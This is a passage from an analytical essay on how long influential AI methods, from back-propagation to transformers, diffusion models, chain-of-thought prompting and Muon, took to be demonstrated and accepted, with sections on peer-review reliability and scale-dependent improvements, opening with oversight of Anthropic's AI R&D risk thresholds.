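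Nobody had hidden a decisive advance, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders therefore learned of this possibility 113 days after the date in question. Anthropic's staff had considered it by August but were not sure.

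Even then, outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot inspect. Showing secret evidence to reviewers lets a few more people know about an advance, but other specialists still cannot check the reviewers' conclusions.

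Reviews can also arrive after the models they cover have stopped being the most capable. An earlier review by METR (2026), dated 8 May, examined Anthropic's February report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review, and by the review's date its staff had been using that model for ten weeks.

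## How long important AI methods waited

AI research has its own examples of ideas that were published long before people used them. These are a closer guide to the next decisive advance than examples from genetics or nuclear physics, but most of the dates are debatable. The end of an acceptance delay is the hardest date to determine, because specialists change their methods one group at a time. A reasonable test is whether most of the leading groups working on a problem had started to use the method or build on it.

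### Six famous breakthroughs

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, compiled the best-known figures in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016. For each of six widely publicised AI successes, he counted the years since the main algorithm was published and since the main dataset was released.

| Breakthrough | Year | Algorithm | Age of algorithm (years) | Dataset | Age of dataset (years) |
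|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | Web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
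| GoogLeNet comes close to people at classifying objects | 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that a shortage of good data may have held AI back, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs are often already in the literature. For example, he suggested that the algorithms a machine would need to pass standard human exams might already exist. Language models passed such exams within about seven years, but they relied on the transformer, which Google researchers published the year after his essay.

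Six successes chosen for their publicity are a small sample. Wissner-Gross did not look for algorithms that worked immediately, or for good datasets that nobody used for twenty years. The gaps for datasets may also be short because teams usually train on the newest suitable data, even when they use a 25-year-old algorithm. The data would then look recent even if something else had caused the delay.

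Several of the dates are also disputable. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) dates the first convolutional network to 1980, which would lengthen the GoogLeNet gap from 25 to 34 years and raise the average to nearly 20. Ending that case with AlexNet in 2012 would shorten the gap by two years. The claim about speech is the most doubtful, because Microsoft did not announce until October 2016 that its software had matched people at transcribing conversation.

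The main limitation of these figures is that they run from publication to a famous result, so they don't measure how long researchers took to accept a method. At best they measure demonstration delay, and they probably overestimate it, since a method can convince specialists long before it makes the news. Separating demonstration delay from acceptance delay requires the history of each method.

### Back-propagation and convolutional networks

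To train a neural network, a computer has to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would change the network's error. Testing the numbers one at a time would take a million runs for a network with a million of them. *Back-propagation* calculates all these effects in a single pass backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards once.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis without mentioning neural networks. According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), Paul Werbos suggested in 1974 that it could be used to train them, but did not publish the idea until 1981, probably because AI was out of favour. Others reinvented the method. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way develop useful internal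 representations of their data, and the method became popular.

People still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who often writes about neglected precursors, says Linnainmaa was apparently the first to describe the efficient, general form of the method. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its essence further back, to work on control theory around 1960. Hinton, whom journalists have sometimes called the inventor, says other people developed it earlier, according to *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023).

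The demonstration delay is 16 years if counted from Linnainmaa's thesis, 12 from Werbos's suggestion and 5 from his publication. The 5-year figure is the fairest measure of how long neural network researchers overlooked something they could easily have read, because they were unlikely to look in a thesis on rounding errors in numerical calculation.

Researchers who already worked on neural networks adopted back-propagation within about two years of the 1986 paper. But most machine learning researchers came to prefer other methods during the 1990s, and they returned to neural networks only after AlexNet. Acceptance across machine learning as a whole therefore took about 27 years.

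Convolutional networks have an even more ambiguous history. They slide the same small pattern detectors across every part of an image, so they can recognise an edge or a curve wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the first one, the neocognitron, in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with back-propagation to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s a system based on their work was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

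A product that reads millions of cheques is convincing by most standards. If the first convincing result came in 1989, demonstration took nine years and acceptance another 24. Sceptics could reply that digits are much easier to recognise than photographs, and that nobody had shown the method working on photographs at scale until AlexNet. On that view, demonstration took 32 years and acceptance one or two. Both readings fit the facts, but only the first supports the view that specialists take years to recognise something that works.

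### LSTM networks and word vectors

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Early versions had trouble connecting items that were far apart, because the training signal shrank at each step. If the signal shrinks by 10% a step, less than 0.003% of it remains after a hundred steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published *long short-term memory* (LSTM), which adds a memory cell and small learned gates that control what enters and leaves it, so that the signal can persist over many steps.

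The 1997 paper that introduced LSTM tested it on artificial puzzles, which it solved even when it had to remember information for over a thousand steps. LSTM's first clear practical success came in 2009, when LSTM networks won three contests in connected handwriting recognition. Google adopted them for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation in 2016. The demonstration delay was therefore 12 years and the acceptance delay about six. If the puzzles were already sufficient evidence of LSTM's value, the acceptance delay was 18 years.

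Language researchers were also slow to accept neural networks. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a network that learned a list of numbers, or *word vector*, for each word, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. *On word embeddings* credits Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston with showing in 2008 that word vectors learned in advance improve performance on other language tasks. Facebook (2018), which by then employed both men, said their ideas took several years to become mainstream because they were so different from other work in the field. Most researchers at the time used shallower methods and designed the inputs by hand.

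As with Stent's premature discoveries, people knew of the work but didn't connect it with their own. The acceptance delay ended after about five years, in 2013, when a Google team led by Tomas Mikolov released word2vec, a fast program for producing word vectors that anyone could run. A convenient tool seems to have done more than any further evidence to win researchers over, much as ChatGPT later did with the general public.

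### Diffusion models

Researchers train a *diffusion model* by adding random noise to pictures in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and teaching a network to undo each step. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in March 2015, borrowing the idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Reviewers accepted the paper at a leading conference, but few researchers followed it up because the method produced much worse pictures than its rivals.

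In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training and improved the network. On a standard set of small photographs, their model scored 3.17 on a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, better than almost any earlier system. A related method that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2019 had scored 25.32. The demonstration delay was therefore a little over five years.

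OpenAI researchers reported in May 2021 that diffusion models had beaten the leading alternative, *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 and the freely available Stable Diffusion in August. By then most leading image generators used diffusion, so acceptance had taken about two years.

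The five years before 2020 are hard to interpret because there was no good result to overlook, but very few people were trying to get one. Ho and colleagues needed no new theory and only fairly modest computing power by 2020 standards, so someone could probably have done much the same work a couple of years earlier.

### Regular learning curves

The next case is a pattern that lets developers predict how much a system will improve with more training. Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at Bell Labs described it in 1993. Training on a large database took a lot of computation, so they trained on smaller parts of it and plotted the error against the number of examples. The error fell along a smooth curve, and they could extend it to predict which system would be best on the full database.

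Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed in December 2017 that such curves appear in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition alike. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured them for language models over a far wider range. They found that the error, L, falls as a small power of the training compute, C:

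L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. The error kept falling at this rate across many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate what a model would gain from a hundred times as much compute before paying for it.

OpenAI acted almost immediately, publishing its much larger GPT-3 model in May 2020. In March 2022, DeepMind published its own measurements and found that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little training data for a given model size. By then the leading companies were all using such curves to plan their training runs. Acceptance took a little over four years from the paper by Hestness and colleagues, and about two years from the one by Kaplan and colleagues.

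The 24-year gap between Cortes and Hestness may be a misleading example of a demonstration delay, though it looks like the longest in AI. Cortes and colleagues successfully used the curves to choose between small systems. The claim that the same regularity would hold for enormous language models, and made them worth building, was different and much bolder, and few people would have had any use for it in 1993.

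### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI published its description of GPT-3 in May 2020 and let some outsiders use the model from June. By most accounts, hobbyists found one of its most useful abilities within weeks. Many of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model usually failed at simple arithmetic, but it often succeeded if the player wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains another early example. One participant in the discussion said the right wording was hard to find and that they had almost given up several times.

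Researchers at Google published the technique as *chain-of-thought prompting* in January 2022, with systematic tests. In May, a group in Tokyo and at Google showed that worked examples were unnecessary, a result discussed in *Impact of let's think step by step is all you need*. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

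*Chain-of-thought reasoning*, from Andy Matuschak's notes, treats the episode as a warning about testing. Researchers in general took a year and a half after a company released a model to learn that it was much more capable than they had thought. Neither slow computers nor the lack of a model can explain the delay. This makes the episode the closest parallel in AI to Noddack's suggestion about fission, which physicists could have tested with the equipment they had.

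But the hobbyists had only scattered examples, and GPT-3 gave different answers each time it ran, so a sceptic could have dismissed a successful conversation as luck. If the first convincing result was the January 2022 paper, the demonstration delay was 18 months, and other researchers were building on the result within about four months. If the July 2020 examples should have been enough, acceptance took almost two years. Either way, the first people to know were players of a game, whereas the fourth view would suggest employees of a leading laboratory.

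### Methods that spread quickly

Some methods were adopted quickly. In September 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one LSTM network to read a sentence and another to produce its translation. Google had begun using a translation system of this general type by the autumn of 2016, two years later.

The *transformer* replaced the LSTM networks in such systems. It processes all the words in a passage at once and uses a mechanism called *attention* to calculate how much each word should influence the others. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had proposed attention in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks. Eight Google researchers published the transformer on 12 June 2017 in a paper that also reported record translation scores, so the demonstration delay was zero. Training had taken three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which many groups could afford, so they could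 check the result. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, beat earlier systems on a wide range of language tests, and most leading language researchers had switched by about then or soon after.

Schmidhuber disputes this date too. In 2021 he and two colleagues proved that a simplified form of attention is mathematically equivalent to a kind of network he had described in the early 1990s. If that network was the first transformer, its demonstration delay was about 26 years. But the proof doesn't cover the form of attention used in the 2017 paper, and nobody in the 1990s showed that such a network could translate. The proof is better evidence that old papers contain useful ideas than that specialists overlooked the transformer.

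In May 2023, a Stanford team published *direct preference optimisation*, a training method that adjusts a language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual approach is more complicated and less stable because it first trains a second model to predict people's preferences. In April 2024, eleven months after the paper, Meta announced that it had used the new method, among others, to train its Llama 3 models.

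The other is Muon, an *optimiser*, meaning a rule for turning the results of back-propagation into changes to the model's numbers. Keller Jordan and colleagues described it in a blog post in December 2024, after using it to set speed records for training a small language model. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that a modified version of Muon could train much larger models with only about half the compute the standard optimiser needed. In July Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion adjustable numbers and was trained with a version of Muon, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which also used Muon. Two serious competitors had adopted the method within about five months of the first large test.

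Halving the compute needed for training is valuable, but it is not a decisive advance as defined here. Muon is still a useful case because its first results came from small models, where many earlier optimisers had looked good before disappointing people. Moonshot had enough chips to find out whether Muon would hold up in larger models, and it did so within three months.

### Whether reviewers can spot important work

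Before most papers appear at a conference, two or more specialists read each one and recommend whether to accept it. If these reviewers could reliably identify important work, new methods would be less likely to be overlooked.

Word2vec is the usual example of reviewers failing to recognise an important method. CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* recounts that reviewers for the ICLR conference in 2013 gave the paper "strong reject" ratings and that it won a major award ten years later. This account conflates two papers. The first, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues' *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), appeared at ICLR only as a workshop poster. The team then wrote a second paper, which NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted the same year. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second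 paper won the Test of Time Award and had over 40,000 citations by then.

NeurIPS always gives this award to a paper from ten years earlier, so the award's date is not evidence of slow recognition. The rejection also caused little delay, since the first paper was online from January 2013 and the team released the program in July. In a review that NeurIPS has published, a reviewer of the second paper noted that subtracting the vector for "Czech" from the vector for "koruna" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "Japan" from "yen". The reviewer found it "puzzling" that the training should produce this, but was willing to take the work seriously.

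Two experiments provide much better evidence than one famous rejection. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits one of them, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed about the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

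*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, when NeurIPS was more than five times as big. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same average rate of 22.7%, would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). So the reviewers did better than chance, but were closer to chance than to full agreement.

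The two committees agreed least about the papers they thought best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters more for a decisive advance than the overall figure does, because many ordinary papers are borderline cases. However, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the choice also depends on other things, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

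| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations over the next seven years, because reviewers who disagree can still be right on average. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). A separate score for likely impact had a slightly higher correlation (0.16). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

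Reviewers recognised some important work early. The paper by Sutskever and colleagues on translation and the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks both appeared at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, and NeurIPS (2024) gave both its Test of Time Award ten years later. In 2023 the conference named the paper on direct preference optimisation a runner-up for its outstanding paper award, within months of publication.

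There is no clear sign that reviewing has become less reliable as the field has grown. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of the variation came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend, although submissions had grown 24-fold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that were not withdrawn.

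Early citations predict a paper's later citations much better than acceptance at a leading conference does. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, followed 3,710 papers on computational linguistics from 2016. Citations in 2019 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2017, but only 0.07 with appearing at the field's main conference. People tend to cite what they see others citing, so early citations partly cause later ones, and the correlation does not prove that early readers judged well. It suggests that an AI paper's reception depends much more on its readers in the first year than on its two or three peer reviewers. Most of those readers can find the paper online whether or not a conference accepts it.

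### Whether acceptance has become faster

The table lists the cases by the date of their first convincing result. Where two results could count as the first, it uses the earlier one for convolutional networks and learning curves, and the first systematic tests for LSTM and step-by-step prompting.

| Method | First published | First convincing result | General use by specialists | Demonstration delay | Acceptance delay |
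|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | 1970 | 1986 | About 1988 in neural network research, 2013 in machine learning | 16 years | 2 or 27 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2013 | 9 years | 24 years |
| Word vectors | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 | 5 years | 5 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009 | 2015 | 12 years | 6 years |
| Translation with two LSTM networks | September 2014 | September 2014 | Autumn 2016 | None | 2 years |
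| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | October 2018 | None | 16 months |
| Learning curves | 1993 | December 2017 | March 2022 | 24 years | 4 years |
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | June 2020 | August 2022 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Step-by-step prompting | July 2020 | January 2022 | May 2022 | 18 months | 4 months |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | May 2023 | April 2024 | None | 11 months |
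| Reasoning models | Method not published | September 2024 | January to March 2025 | Unknown | 4 to 6 months |
| Muon | December 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 2 months | 5 months |

Acceptance delays look much shorter than they used to be. Results from before 2010 took at least five years to be accepted, apart from the early enthusiasm for back-propagation. The longest delay for a result since 2014 was about four years, and the four most recent were each accepted in less than a year.

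The early cases are not fully independent, however. Back-propagation, convolutional networks, word vectors and LSTM are all neural network methods, and all became generally accepted within a few years of AlexNet. They may amount to a single case, in which AI researchers were very slow to accept neural networks. That slowness would still be worrying if a decisive advance came from outside the approach that most researchers now favour, as Byrnes expects.

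The recent delays are also short partly because little time has passed. Moonshot reported its large test of Muon less than two years ago, so Muon cannot yet have an acceptance delay of five years. The table would also omit a method that worked equally well in February 2025 but that everybody has ignored since. The results from 2014 to 2017 avoid the first problem, because specialists have had at least nine years to accept them, and their delays ranged from 16 months to four years. But there are only three of these results, and all are famous, so the second problem remains.

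Acceptance therefore probably now takes months for a method that clearly improves the kind of model companies already build. There is much less evidence that the wait for a convincing demonstration has shortened. Diffusion models waited five years, even though AI research was already growing quickly. Step-by-step prompting was easy to try, but still took 18 months to go from use in a game to a proper test.

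## Whether those methods were overlooked or could not yet work

Unless the methods could have worked earlier, long waits like those of convolutional networks and diffusion models are not evidence that experts miss working advances. Slow computers, missing data and small experiments each explain some of the waits. In other cases, researchers had everything they needed but never tested the method properly.

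### Slow computers

An idea wins the *hardware lottery* if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term, and its main example of an idea that lost is deep neural networks, which have many layers. Most of the necessary methods existed by 1989, but suitable hardware did not.

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor works through its instructions more or less one at a time and fetches numbers from memory along a single channel, so it spends much of its time waiting. A graphics chip, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, because video games have to redraw millions of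 pixels many times a second. Researchers began using these chips for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Essays from the early 1980s argued that neural networks needed computers that did many things in parallel, and several groups built such machines. Hooker thinks most of them, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programs better than neural networks. In an interview for Web of Stories, however, one of the people behind the Connection Machine says that the basic design was right but too slow by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". On either account, a neural network researcher could not have bought a suitable computer, even with a generous budget.

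*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) shows how much computing speed mattered. It describes a plain network, trained with ordinary back-propagation on one graphics card, that misread 0.35% of a standard set of handwritten digits. The best earlier method, which was more complicated, misread 0.39%. The network had 12 million adjustable numbers and took 114.5 hours to train. An ordinary processor was about 40 times slower than the card and would have needed roughly 190 days. The researchers estimate that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the same training would have taken about ten years.

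Back-propagation had been popular since 1986, but Nvidia did not make its graphics chips much easier to program until 2007. In the case of this experiment, researchers therefore overlooked a usable method for about three years.

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list four reasons Geoffrey Hinton has given for the early disappointments: datasets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, badly chosen starting values, and the wrong *non-linearity*, the simple function that each unit in a network applies to its input. The figures are rough; in the lecture transcribed as *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he says hundreds and thousands instead. Researchers in 1990 could do little about the first two problems, but they could have fixed the others by changing a few lines of code. If those fixes were essential, researchers overlooked something. But Cireşan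 and colleagues still set the record with an old S-shaped function and simple random starting values, so speed was the main obstacle, at least for handwritten digits.

### Missing data

Wissner-Gross found short gaps between dataset and breakthrough, which we would expect if a lack of data had held the algorithms back. But we would also expect short gaps if slow computers had held them back, because people tend to collect very large datasets only when computers can process them. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train the old algorithm on the new data using an old computer.

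Data did not always come last. The dataset of handwritten digits was already twelve years old in 2010, when Cireşan and colleagues enlarged it by stretching and rotating the images. Data may have come last for photographs, though. Graphics chips were fairly easy to program from 2007, but ImageNet did not appear until 2009, and AlexNet learned from more than a million of its labelled pictures.

Data may also explain some of the progress that people credit to algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters tend to call all progress that doesn't come from extra computing power "algorithmic progress", although a large fraction of it comes from better data. He relies on his experience and offers no detailed measurements.

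### Advantages that grow with scale

Some methods work from the beginning, but their advantage over older methods is too small to notice until somebody trains a large model. A method is a *scale-dependent improvement* if its advantage grows with training compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much these improvements matter. An earlier study had estimated that developers using the methods of 2023 could match a language model trained with the methods of 2012 using about 1/22,000 of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which new methods produced this gain.

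Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Two of the more important modern parts, including the optimiser, each reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9, while others reduced it by less than 5%. All the parts together explained less than a tenfold gain. Reversing four of the changes at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3, although multiplying their separate effects gives 3.4. The researchers compare using old parts in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

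They also noticed that papers introducing a method report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside other methods. Experienced readers therefore have good reason to discount the modest improvements reported in new papers, even though one of those improvements might prove important.

Next they trained LSTM networks and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million adjustable numbers. Some of a language model's error can never disappear, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the error fell as a power of the training compute, C:

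LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)

Ten times as much compute removed about 14% of the remaining error for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. The transformer's advantage grew even within these small experiments. In the paper's first version, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 26 times as much to reach a better one. In the current version, those figures are 8 and 29. A transformer with older parts improved almost as fast as a modern one (its exponent was 0.089), so the difference came from the basic design.

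Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the largest models of 2023 and added estimates for methods they had not tested. In their first version, they accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold. They have lowered this to 3,360-fold in the current version, which is a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers multiplied by a 9.5-fold gain from everything else. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is on a logarithmic scale, where the change to transformers makes up 72% of the total.

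All of this depends on extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The general pattern is more certain than the numbers, because the switch to transformers and a second scale-dependent change still account for most of the progress in each case.

The second change came in 2022, when DeepMind corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how much training data to use. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that a developer who followed the old advice used only about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 7 times as much at 10²³.

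### How a small test can mislead

An invented example shows why a scale-dependent improvement is easy to discard. Suppose that the remaining error, E, of an old and a new method follows these curves:

Old: E = 2.00 × (C / 10¹⁷)^(−0.08)

New: E = 1.98 × (C / 10¹⁷)^(−0.10)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
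| 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.1 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.38 | 1.25 | 3.6 times |
| 10²¹ | 0.96 | 0.79 | 11 times |
| 10²³ | 0.66 | 0.50 | 36 times |
| 10²⁵ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 113 times |

A small laboratory that can afford runs of 10¹⁷ FLOP finds that the new method reduces the error by 1%. This may be luck, because repeating a training run with different random starting values can change the result by a similar amount. The comparison is also unfair to the new method, because other researchers have spent years finding the best settings for the old one. If poor settings raise the new method's error by 2%, it will do worse than the old method. The laboratory would reasonably drop it, although even with those poor settings it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of almost 90 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

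A company that plans to spend $100 million on one training run has more reason to test the method at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP first. It would see the method's advantage grow between the two tests, and it would have to spend over $11 billion to match the final model using the old method.

But the laboratory could have done better without a larger computer. The new method's error is 9% higher than the old method's at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 4% higher at 10¹⁶, and 1% lower at 10¹⁷. Three small tests would have revealed this trend, which a single test could not. Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference between LSTMs and transformers with final experiments that took only three days on eight graphics chips. But they already had a good idea of what they would find, and most new methods would show no such trend.

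Rankings can change over a small range of model sizes in real experiments too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes tests of how many times a model should be trained on the same text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave better results than 24 for a model with 35 million adjustable numbers, but 24 was clearly better at 80 million. Developers still base many of their decisions on small experiments, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls "ubiquitous" in language model development but not always reliable. On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until they are very large.

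The transformer did not have this problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was already about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017, which helps to explain why it had no demonstration delay.

### How much may be left to find

Byrnes, who expects a small group to find a much better approach than language models, interprets the same evidence differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post. He thinks AI researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer, have made language models perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018.

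He considers the mistake about training data an exception that proves little. He argues that it hardly mattered until training runs became enormous, and that DeepMind found it "pretty soon" after that, even though finding it required many expensive runs. This is a little generous, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, an amount at which the old advice was already very wasteful, and the correction came almost two years later.

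Byrnes also gives data a large role. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 a hobbyist could train a model to match it for $73. He guesses that this 600-fold saving came from better data (a factor of 8), cheaper hardware (6), better learning methods (5) and engineering (2.5).

If Byrnes is right, few large improvements to language models remain unused in old papers, and a decisive advance would need a change of approach. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find ways to save compute, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. He guessed that these savings add up to about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some savings twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency they lost by moving to more chips. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language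 models, while Amodei has a great deal. But Anthropic does not publish its methods, so outsiders cannot check Amodei's estimate.

### Sorting the cases

The table groups the main delays by their most likely cause. The dates show the period that needs explaining, which is sometimes only part of the full delay.

| Method | Period | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks trained with back-propagation | 1986 to 2007 | Unusable: training would have taken years |
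| Convolutional networks for photographs | 1989 to 2009 | Unusable: slow computers and too few labelled pictures |
| Learning curves for very large models | 1993 to 2017 | Mostly unusable: nobody could train such models |
| Correct amount of training data | January 2020 to March 2022 | Usable but untested at scale |
| Muon | December 2024 to February 2025 | Usable but untested at scale |
| Back-propagation in neural networks | 1981 to 1986 | Overlooked: the 1986 experiments used tiny networks |
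| Word vectors | 2008 to 2013 | Overlooked, though early versions were slow to train |
| Diffusion models | About 2018 to 2020 | Overlooked: the computing power was available |
| Step-by-step prompting | July 2020 to January 2022 | Overlooked: anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it |

LSTM is hard to place in any one of these classes. Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm, that LSTM's success at reading handwriting persuaded many sceptics. Alex Graves and his colleagues first needed a way to train a network on a line of writing without marking where each letter begins, and they published one in 2006. The lack of such a method therefore explains at least part of the delay in LSTM's acceptance.

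The methods that took longest to be accepted were ones that could not yet work, while the overlooked methods took between about 18 months and five years. The longest delays are therefore weaker evidence of slow recognition than they appear. Computer vision researchers took 24 years to accept convolutional networks, but for about twenty of those years the networks could not have handled ordinary photographs. The researchers were mostly right about what the method could do for them at the time, although they were wrong about its future.

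### Which delays could happen again

Computing power is now far less scarce, so a lack of suitable hardware should rarely delay methods that run well on graphics chips, though it might delay others. Hooker gives the example of the *capsule network*, which was proposed as a successor to the convolutional network. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. When Hooker wrote, designing a new kind of chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, and few companies would pay that for an unproven idea. Other methods may have the same problem, and nobody can yet tell which of them are good.

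Working methods that nobody has tested at scale are the most likely to cause a delay now. Researchers publish far more small improvements than companies can try in large training runs. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that these methods become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by now, even a badly built one would be obviously better than an LSTM, because it might cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 where a good one would cut it by 1,000. An improvement whose benefit grows with scale could therefore go unnoticed for a while, but probably not through many more increases in the size of training runs.

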